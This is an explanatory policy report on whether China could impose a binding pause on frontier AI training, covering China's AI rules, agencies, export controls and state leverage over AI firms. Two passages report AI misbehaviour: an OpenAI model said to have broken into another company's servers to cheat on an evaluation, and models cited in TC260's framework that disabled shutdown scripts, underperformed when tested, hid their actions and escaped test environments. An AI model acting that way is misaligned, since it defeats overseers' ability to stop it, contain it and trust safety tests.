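# Could China impose a binding pause on AI development?

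## What would a binding AI pause in China mean?

A binding AI pause in China would be a government order that stops Chinese companies from training general-purpose AI models more capable than those that already exist, for a set time or until some condition is met. To be binding, it would need an authority that can detect and punish companies that continue in secret. The Chinese government has never issued such an order. China and the United States are home to nearly all the companies that build the world's most capable general-purpose models, and private firms do most of the work in both countries.

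Slowing AI development became a more mainstream idea in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help "pace" the industry, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026). News had just come out that an OpenAI model had broken into another company's servers to cheat on an evaluation. A broader debate about slowing down followed in September. Such debates eventually raise the question of what China would do. People tend to conflate whether the Chinese party-state (the Communist Party and the government it directs) could halt its AI companies with whether it would want to.

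### What a pause would stop

Developers build a model by training it, which means running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers. Compute is the processing power those chips supply. Running a finished model for users also takes compute, and the same data centre can both train and run models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, so last year's frontier model usually isn't one now.

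If Beijing ordered a pause, Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi models, would have to suspend any training run meant to produce a model better than the best existing ones. It could still sell access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and train small models to read X-rays or sort parcels.

A slowdown, which many people now call pacing, is milder than a pause because capabilities still advance, but at a lower rate. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, examines an American version that would limit the compute labs may use or their use of AI to automate AI research. Under a Chinese rule of that kind, Alibaba would still train the next version of its Qwen model, but would finish it later.

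Bans on deployment and freezes on compute are sometimes mistaken for a pause on development. A deployment ban would stop ByteDance from putting a new model into its Doubao chatbot, but its engineers could go on training the next one. ChinaTalk makes the same point about American proposals to hold models back for safety testing, which would delay releases but not the growth of capabilities. China already requires AI models to pass a government review before release, and this too restricts release rather than training. A compute freeze would stop Tencent from adding chips to its data centres, but the company could still train on the chips it has. Its models would probably keep improving for a while, since researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware.

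### What would make it binding

To judge whether a rule binds in China, it is more useful to ask whether some authority can detect and punish breaches than whether a court will enforce it, against the government if necessary. The court test is the obvious one in many countries, but it is not much use in China because the Party stands above the courts and no judge can overturn a Party decision. An authority could detect and punish breaches through quite different instruments.

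A statute from the National People's Congress, China's legislature, would be the most public form of pause and probably the most durable, but it would be slow to pass. After ChatGPT appeared, China put off its plans for a comprehensive AI law and adjusted its existing rules piece by piece, according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

Ministries and regulators can write administrative rules much faster. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other agencies that July. To be binding, a rule must also be specific enough to enforce. An earlier CAC regulation required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", a provision the Carnegie Endowment considers too vague to enforce. A pause that only banned "dangerous" models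 would have the same problem, whereas a numerical limit on training compute would at least give inspectors something to measure.

The Party can also order a pause without publishing it, by having officials call in a company's executives and tell them to stop. Such an order could take effect within days and may bind companies in China very strongly. But it would be nearly worthless as a promise to the US government, which could neither confirm that the order existed nor notice if the Party withdrew it.

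A treaty would give Washington its promise, but no police force could enforce it. The penalty for cheating would be that the other side stops complying too, or retaliates. China would also need to use one of the domestic instruments to make the treaty binding on a company in Hangzhou. Many of the AI agreements that governments sign are much weaker than treaties. The Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which China signed in November 2023, creates no legal duties.

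### The companies a pause would have to reach

Most of the growth in Chinese AI comes from innovation at private firms, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Beijing's industrial policy. Six developers matter most for a pause.

| Company | Main models | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | Shares trade in New York and Hong Kong |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Shares trade in Hong Kong |
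| ByteDance | Doubao, Seed | Private |
| DeepSeek | V and R series | Private; grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Private; Alibaba is a backer |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | Shares trade in Hong Kong since January 2026 |

Moonshot may not remain privately held. It told investors in July 2026 that it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the blogger thezvi in *On Kimi K3*.

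None of the six is a state-owned enterprise, but the level of state backing varies. Zhipu's public funding is the most visible and comes from the investment funds of several Chinese cities. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in 2019, and it plans a second listing in Shanghai, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to RAND, the rest of the industry can draw on an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups and on vouchers for cheap compute. Public laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Lab also do their own research.

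The field includes more than those six developers. *Red Lines* (2026), a study by the Washington security think tank CNAS, examines seven leading developers. It adds Baidu and MiniMax to the six and leaves out ByteDance.

All of these companies work with much less compute than their American rivals. Of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022, 72% is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. American export controls on advanced chips are part of the reason.

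Many Chinese developers also release their models with open weights. The weights are the internal numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Open source, strictly speaking, also includes the training data and code (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access to their models. A pause could not recall a model that others have already downloaded, and people outside China could go on modifying it.

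Chinese labs also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk mentions one campaign in which Alibaba had 151 million exchanges with an American model. Sources disagree about how much this helps. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that the American advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months and that distillation cuts this lead in half. ChinaTalk acknowledges that there is little evidence for the effect of distillation in this estimate. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models closely, argued after the release of Kimi K3 in July that distillation from American models had contributed little or nothing to it.

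### How far behind China is

The newest measurements run from a near tie to about eight months. Most of the spread comes from what people chose to measure.

The near tie comes from Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report compares models using scores from Arena, a site where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%".

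That percentage means very little, because Arena's scale resembles chess ratings and has no natural zero. The 39-point gap is easier to interpret: under the usual chess formula, voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, or 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)). But votes depend on what people notice in a short exchange, which may not include whether a model can finish a long engineering task. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high rank partly reflects adaptation to the site.

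Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days by taking an open-weight model's score on a composite index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, which is where the figure of about three months comes from. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that, though the model had not changed. The method also compares open models with closed ones, and only incidentally China with the United States, so it would miss a better closed model if a Chinese company had one.

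China's position looks worse in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157 and GPT-5.5, from April, scored 162, which puts the Chinese model six to seven months behind. Some index scores rest on only a few tests. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

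The eight-month estimate comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public coding benchmark that developers know well, V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a coding test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

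CAISI estimated the lag by combining the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, using a method from exam marking. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A single ability score is a crude measure of a model, and CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

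Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. All the gaps given in months are measured from public release dates. American labs often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the gap. About six months is a reasonable working estimate for released models, while three months is an optimistic one from Beijing's point of view.

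### Three cases

The gap between Chinese and American models affects what a pause would mean. An order against training models "more capable than those that exist" could set the limit at the best model in the world or the best in China, and every frontier model since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's index. If the limit were the world's best model, a Chinese lab could keep training for months before it had to stop, but if it were China's best model, the leading Chinese lab would have to stop at once.

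If China paused alone, American labs would carry on, and their lead over China would grow by roughly a month for every month the pause lasted. Beijing would need its own reason to accept that, such as fear of losing control of a system built in China.

China could also pause together with the United States, in which case the two countries would have to negotiate the ceiling on AI capability. A common ceiling at the level of the world's best model would stop the American leader immediately but allow Chinese companies about half a year of further progress. Separate ceilings at each country's current level would stop both and preserve the American lead. China would prefer the common ceiling and the United States would prefer separate ones, and each would want a way to check the other's data centres.

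In the last case, a rival asks China to pause and means to stay ahead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants American companies to slow down, but by no more than their lead over China, and wants democracies to keep that lead "as large as possible". Amodei is writing about American restraint, but Chinese restraint on the same terms would mean accepting second place for as long as the arrangement lasted. Beijing also could not expect the pressure to ease once the American lead was big enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be to feel comfortable slowing down, nobody had a clear answer.

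## How does China regulate AI development today?

China has no general AI law. The government regulates AI through narrower laws, agency rules and technical standards, nearly all of which apply when a company offers a model to the public or transfers it abroad. Training a model, however powerful, brings a company under very few of them. The main instruments in early December 2026 were these:

| Instrument | Main authority | Status | What brings a company under it |
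|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, AI article | National People's Congress | In force since January 2026 | Nothing; the article addresses the state |
| Recommendation algorithm rules | CAC | In force since March 2022 | Recommending content to users |
| Deep synthesis rules | CAC | In force since January 2023 | Offering tools that generate or alter media |
| Generative AI measures | CAC and six other agencies | In force since August 2023 | Offering a service to the mainland public |
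| Ethics review measures | Science ministry | In force since December 2023 | Doing sensitive research |
| AI agent policy | CAC, economic planner, industry ministry | Issued May 2026 | Developing or offering agents |
| Agent-safety standard | State standards bodies | In drafting | Not yet settled |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260, a standards committee | Published September 2026 | Nothing; it is voluntary |
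| Export control catalogue, AI additions | Commerce and science ministries | Draft, with registration already in force | Transferring listed technology abroad |

### The agencies

The Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy after China published its national AI plan in 2017. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which began by managing online content, overtook it between 2020 and 2022, when recommendation algorithms were already choosing what hundreds of millions of people read and watched. After ChatGPT's release, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, also gained influence. The Carnegie Endowment infers this partly from the 2023 generative AI rules, which the NDRC signed second, after the CAC and before five other agencies. Signature order affects budgets and careers in the Chinese bureaucracy.

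A limit on training would span the responsibilities of several agencies. The CAC is familiar with the models, but mostly as sources of content. The science ministry deals with research, the NDRC and the industry ministry deal with the industry that pays for it, and the commerce ministry controls exports. None of them is clearly responsible for what a private company trains in its own data centre.

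### The laws

The Cybersecurity Law is the highest-ranking instrument in the table. In its amended version, in force since January 2026, an article on AI commits the state to support research on algorithms, build up training data and compute, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, but places no new duties on companies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, describes the article as mainly a policy signal and an example of how China now legislates on AI, by adding provisions to existing laws.

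China has increasingly favoured that approach over the proposed general AI law. In 2023, the State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law among the bills it planned to send to the legislature, and several groups of scholars published their own model laws in response. The 2025 plan dropped the bill and referred more loosely to legislating for the healthy development of AI. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led one of the expert drafts, argued that the project was evolving and had not stalled. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, Zhang reads the new wording as a shift towards updating many laws, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law, instead of rushing out a single one.

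There are some signs of renewed interest in a broader AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into such legislation. But research is an early stage, and the drafts that scholars were discussing in October were their own and had no official standing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* covered an updated version of one draft, which would protect whistleblowers and widen ethics review. If it became law, it would matter for a pause, because a secret training run is much harder to hide when employees can safely report it.

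Local governments may move first, since China often tests policies in a few places before adopting them nationally. *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, counted six provincial-level jurisdictions, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence. These policies mainly promote development but also include provisions on ethics and safety testing.

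### The rules on content

The CAC wrote its first two AI regulations to keep control of information. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms made platforms let users switch off personalised feeds. The 2023 rules on deep synthesis, the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar media, required labels on AI-generated content and real-name registration for users. Neither has much to do with advanced AI, but they created a register in which companies must record their algorithms, and they gave CAC officials practice in questioning AI companies about their products. The CAC later built its review of generative AI on that register and experience.

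The generative AI rules were the first that could have applied to the training of large models, but the CAC narrowed them before they took effect. The April 2023 draft covered anyone who developed or used generative AI products to provide services to the public in mainland China. The final text, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, covers only the provision of those services and expressly exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The change was limited, since the draft was already aimed at public services, but the exemption removed the room the draft had left to argue that development itself fell under the rules.

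The CAC softened other provisions too. The draft required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, a standard the Carnegie Endowment calls effectively impossible. The final version requires them to take effective measures to improve the data in those respects. The CAC also dropped the draft's three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content.

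Scholars had held roundtables and published specific amendments, while companies lobbied more quietly. Baidu was prominent among the companies, and had released a limited version of its Ernie Bot a month before the draft appeared. Zhang Linghan summed up the outcome with a phrase common in Party circles, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The episode is good evidence that Chinese AI companies can get a rule weakened while it is open for comment, but it is less informative about whether they could weaken an order that the leadership issues without consulting them.

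### Ethics review

Ethics review is the only part of China's AI regulation that applies to research itself. Under measures issued in 2023 by the science ministry and nine other agencies, an organisation doing sensitive research, including AI research, must set up an ethics committee. The committee approves projects before they begin, normally reviews them at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

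Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include highly autonomous decision systems for situations with risks to safety or health, and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, a category that could arguably cover general-purpose chatbots. The organisation must enter an approved project in a national register within 30 days.

On paper, the committee's power is quite strong, because it can halt work that has not produced anything yet. But the company appoints the committee, and its members would have to stop their own employer's most valuable project. The measures also set no limit on how capable a model may be, so a committee would have little basis for objecting that a model is too capable.

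### From training to release

Suppose Moonshot AI wants to train a successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro and offer it as a chatbot in China. It does not need a licence to start training. If its ethics committee decides the project needs outside review, the project will appear in the national register, but nobody in government will have examined the model. The *Interim Measures* require training data to come from lawful sources and respect copyright and personal information. However, these rules bind Moonshot as the provider of a public service, so regulators would normally check compliance only when it applies to launch one.

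Once training ends, Moonshot can let its own engineers use the model for as long as it likes, because the exemption covers internal use. If it held a model back from release for months, as American labs often do, regulators would not learn of it from the filing system.

The public launch is what triggers a review. Any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm, and in practice this covers general chatbots. Moonshot does the first round of testing itself or hires an outside firm. It follows a standard on basic security requirements from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The 2024 version lists 31 risks and sets numerical pass marks:

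- Staff must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable.
- The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, such as requests to incite subversion.
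- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions it ought to answer. This stops companies from passing by making the model refuse anything sensitive.

A national standard replaced TC260's 2024 version in November 2025 and kept the same approach. Of the 31 risks in the 2024 version, eight concern content that violates "core socialist values" and nine concern discrimination. Most of the others concern unfair commercial practices and individual rights. TC260 also told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for these risks. A model with dangerous capabilities could therefore still pass easily if its output was inoffensive and politically acceptable.

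Moonshot then sends its results to the CAC's local office in Beijing, where Moonshot is based, and gives officials access to the model. This is the first time a regulator sees the model. Local officials check the documents and test the model with their own questions, then pass the application to the central CAC, which decides whether to approve it. An app that calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a simpler local registration.

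If the model fails, Moonshot has to fix it and try again before it can launch the service. It does not have to delete the model or stop training. Failing usually leads to more training, because companies normally correct bad answers by fine-tuning the model. After launch, the CAC can require the company to explain its data and algorithms and to correct faults. In serious cases, the CAC can suspend or close the service.

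This system does not clearly cover open-weight models, because uploading a file for others to download may not count as providing a service. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests China may introduce "tiered governance" for such models, while still backing open weights as a hedge against American chip controls.

### Agents

The newest rules deal with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

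Loss of control has a narrower meaning in this policy than in most debates about a pause. The policy addresses agents that do something they shouldn't while working for a user, and the remedy is to be able to switch them off. It does not address whether a company should build a more capable agent.

China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the first of its kind in the world. Most Chinese AI standards are formally only recommendations, even where regulators expect companies to follow them. But under China's Standardisation Law, companies may not produce, sell or provide anything that fails to meet a mandatory standard. Depending on how the drafters define a compliant agent, the new standard could apply to earlier stages of development than the filing system does.

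China relies on duties for developers and on tests, and has not taken up Anthropic's proposal to place independent monitors inside AI companies. The Straits Times' version of *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* notes that Chinese standards let developers commission third-party assessments and are written with the expectation that outside researchers will audit open models. These checks work well enough for finished models, but only someone inside the company, or with access to its data centre, would notice a forbidden training run.

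### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260's safety framework deals more directly with the fears behind a pause than any other document in the system, but it is also one of the weakest in legal force. TC260 published the third version on September 14, 2026, under the guidance of the CAC and with help from companies and research institutes.

The preface of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says AI already shows signs of accelerating itself through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. It calls for attention and vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed people's ability to foresee and control them.

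In 2024, the framework treated loss of control, in which an AI might copy itself, gather resources and seek power, as a future possibility that could not be ruled out. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times. In 2026, TC260 says the acceleration has begun.

TC260 also gives examples of models that have misbehaved. Some resisted shutdown and disabled the script meant to stop them. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of their test environment and into real external systems to raise their scores. This closely resembles the OpenAI incident of July 2026, though TC260 names no company. It concludes that such behaviour creates new problems for controlling and interrupting AI systems and for trusting safety tests.

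The response is mild by comparison. A principle on preventing loss of control calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. TC260 had already issued practice guidelines in September 2025 for classifying and responding to AI security incidents. These measures all assume that development continues and that people catch problems as they arise.

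The section on principles opens by giving development and safety equal weight, then calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and then makes preventing risk both the starting point and the goal. Taken literally, these three statements are inconsistent. The Party has used the phrase "first priority" for decades to describe economic development in general, so TC260 may have included it partly out of habit. Even so, officials could quote it to support faster AI development, and those who wanted to slow AI down would have to argue against it.

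Two other passages would help the first official. TC260 calls for prompt measures against risks to "human survival and development", and for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risk. It also proposes grading AI risks by how intelligent a system is and by where and how widely people use it. A rule that stopped only the most capable models would need such a scale.

TC260's list of safety risks also includes the use of export controls to cut other countries off from chips and software. The list names no country, but the United States is the obvious candidate. On this view, American chip controls are themselves a threat to AI safety, and a pause that left them in place would address only some of the listed risks.

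The framework has no legal force. In an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it guidance that regulators can still use as a yardstick when they supervise companies. TC260 also wrote the standard on which the filing tests are based, so ideas from the framework could later become requirements for passing those tests.

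### The draft export controls

In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The proposal came closer than any earlier rule to defining a class of advanced models. The American law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the AI items, which range from malicious code generation, whose export would be banned, to chip design and large computing clusters, which would need an export licence.

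For large models, companies would need a licence to export the core technology, including weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters (individual weights).
- It ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as overall performance, usage or safety, at the time of export.

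The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) suggests that export controls apply to a model only if it was also trained on "important data", a legal category for information that could harm national security if it leaked. Akin and the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), treat training on such data as a separate ground for control, which is probably the correct reading.

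The three conditions apply to very different sets of models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that no released Chinese model had reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by October 20, and that the largest was at roughly 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of that level. Four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

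A model can exceed the size threshold while staying far below the compute threshold because many Chinese labs use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a fraction of the parameters are used for any one piece of text. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active at a time. If Alibaba had trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, the run would have taken about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. With all 2.4 trillion parameters active, it would have taken about 4.3 × 10²⁶, well above the compute threshold.

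Some of these definitions would be more useful for a pause than others. A company knows roughly how many parameters and operations a model will need before training starts, so an inspector could apply either limit in advance. A model's world ranking is known only after someone has built and tested it, which is too late. The compute limit would stop a Chinese lab today only if it planned a run about five times larger than the biggest so far. The parameter limit would already affect Alibaba, which said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters. But ChinaTalk points out that parameter count is a design choice, and a lab could keep its next model just under the two-trillion limit.

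One advantage of the top-ten condition is that it moves with the frontier, while fixed numbers go out of date. The commerce ministry has also promised to remove outdated technologies from the list, according to its answers to reporters in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

In the same answers, the ministry gave safety as a reason for the controls and spoke of keeping AI under human control. The details of the controls fit commercial and strategic motives at least as well. ChinaTalk groups the controls on frontier models with those that mainly protect intellectual property. It also links a provision on foreign takeovers to Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed.

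The controls have wide exemptions. They do not cover technology that is already public through open weights or academic papers, or access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, which is how most foreign customers use Chinese models. New open releases would qualify for automatic licensing. A company that trained a ten-trillion-parameter model and kept it in China would not need a licence.

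The comment period for the controls ended on November 15, but they were still a proposal when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) was posted on December 3. A temporary registration duty, however, has been binding since October 16. Companies must register with the commerce ministry before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad or license them to foreign users. Within a week of that date, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Akin considers the exact scope of the duty unsettled.

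### Which rule could stop a training run?

None of China's AI-specific rules lets a regulator stop a training run because the model would be too capable. The CAC can close a chatbot and the commerce ministry can block a transfer, but the company could keep training in either case.

The ethics review measures come closest to a power to pause AI development, since a committee can end a research project before it produces anything. To impose a pause this way, the science ministry would have to either tell companies' committees what to decide, or add frontier training to the list of projects that need outside experts and then make sure the experts refused approval.

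China's general security laws give the state a broader power. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, the state can review any data processing that may affect national security, and its decision is final. The law defines processing to include the collection, storage and use of data, which very likely covers training a model on trillions of words. Officials could therefore probably use the law to justify stopping a particular training run, although there is no known case of their doing so. Executives might also comply with an informal instruction without asking for its legal basis.

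To use any of these powers, officials would first need to know that a training run was under way, and no rule requires companies to report one. Beijing could quickly issue a notice requiring companies to register large training runs before they start. The commerce ministry's similar registration duty took effect on the day it was announced, before the ministry had received any comments on the draft, and it includes a definition of an advanced model that officials could reuse.

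## How much control does the state have over private AI companies?

The Chinese state owns very little of the companies that build China's best AI models, but it has many other ways to make them obey. The companies depend on officials for investment, customers and permits, and their executives may need permission to travel, so officials can apply pressure without an AI law. Officials can use these powers to punish a company much more easily than to find out what it is doing, and a pause would require them to do both.

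### Shares and board seats

*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examined 15 companies that the science ministry had named "AI national champions". In December 2024, the state owned an average of 6.17% of each company, and ten of the 15, including Baidu and Tencent, had no state ownership. The list is dated. It includes several facial recognition companies but not ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu.

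A golden share is a small stake, often 1%, that gives the state more influence than its size suggests because it carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto over investments and senior appointments. The China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC controls, is an important holder. In 2021, a state entity partly owned by the fund bought 1% of a key ByteDance subsidiary in China and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The fund has also bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. Cheng and Lim mostly measured ownership at parent companies, so their average does not reflect these stakes.

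One director out of three can't order engineers to stop training, although a veto could block spending on a new data centre. During a pause, the seat would probably be most useful for gathering information, because directors see budgets and major projects. But the Party first proposed such shares in 2013 for state media companies, and the CAC has mostly used them where it worries about content, so the subsidiary with the government director may not be the one that trains the models.

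State investors also buy ordinary minority stakes. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, held about 12% of the speech recognition company iFlytek by 2021. It nominates at least one member of a committee that advises iFlytek's board on major investments and research priorities, but it promised not to increase its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. The city funds that back Zhipu have leverage for a different reason, which is that a start-up that regularly needs new money has good reason to keep its investors happy.

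### Party committees

Chinese company law requires companies to support Party organisations among their staff, and the Party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three Party members work. All the big technology companies have them. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the committee usually has no formal say over the business. But senior managers often belong to it, so the Party can use it to pass on instructions and hear about problems.

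For example, in April 2018 the broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke-sharing app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology within a day and promised to strengthen the Party's work inside the company and hire thousands more content reviewers. ByteDance's Party committee became more important afterwards, as part of the company's effort to make amends.

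Many founders also hold political positions. Tencent's Pony Ma and Baidu's Robin Li have held seats in national political bodies. Cheng and Lim cite an earlier study of China's 100 largest private companies, which found only five whose founder or controller had no formal ties to the party-state. Most of these positions carry little power, but they give officials regular access to the people who run the companies.

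### Contracts and licences

The state is a major customer for AI and cloud computing, and it can take its business elsewhere. In 2021, the city of Tianjin told companies it controlled to move their data from private clouds, including Alibaba's and Tencent's, to a state-backed one, according to Reuters. Cheng and Lim think public contracts tie AI companies to the state less than many people assume. The contracts restrict how companies may use government data, so companies often train on other data. Losing public customers would be expensive for some developers, but it would not stop them from training a model.

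Licences are more powerful because a company can't legally sell some products without one. Chinese regulators approved no new video games from late July 2021 until April 2022. Tencent, the country's largest games company, could keep selling its old games but had to wait to launch new ones. The CAC could similarly refuse to approve new chatbots from any company that broke a pause. ByteDance would have a lot to lose, since its chatbot Doubao depends on the Chinese public. The threat would be weaker for a company that wanted a powerful model mainly for its own engineers.

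### Unpublished instructions and chips

Chinese regulators often tell companies what to do without publishing an order. In September 2025, the CAC told companies including Alibaba to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that can be used for AI, and to cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. Companies then told their suppliers to stop all work related to the chip, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips*.

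This is good evidence that Chinese AI companies will give up compute when a regulator tells them to, even without a published rule. They gave up less than they might have, though, because Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within American export limits, so it was not one of Nvidia's best. Cancelled orders are also easy to check, since the supplier knows about them.

In 2026, the industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others to report how many units of a newer Nvidia chip they planned to buy, and told some companies it intended to approve the purchases, according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). Before the chips arrive, officials learn from such reports roughly how much compute each company will have, but not how the company will use it.

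### Limits on travel

Beijing has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned enterprises. By May 2026, it had extended these restrictions to leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. These staff now need approval before they go abroad. Previously, some AI engineers had to report their trips but did not always need permission. Officials decide whom to restrict based on their importance to the country, not only their seniority.

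The legal basis became clearer on September 15, when new rules allowed exit bans on people deemed to endanger China's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that officials began telling some AI and chip executives later that month that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for a short holiday.

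Beijing introduced these limits to stop technology from leaking abroad, but they would also help enforce a pause. A team that wanted to continue a forbidden project in Singapore would have trouble getting there, and officials would already have a list of the people most able to train a frontier model. But the limits may encourage ambitious engineers to leave China early in their careers, before officials add them to the list.

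### The Manus takeover

Manus, whose AI agents run on other companies' models, became a test of whether a company could escape Beijing's control by leaving China. It moved to Singapore, cut most of its Chinese team and stopped serving users in China. Meta then agreed to buy it, for about $2 billion according to Reuters.

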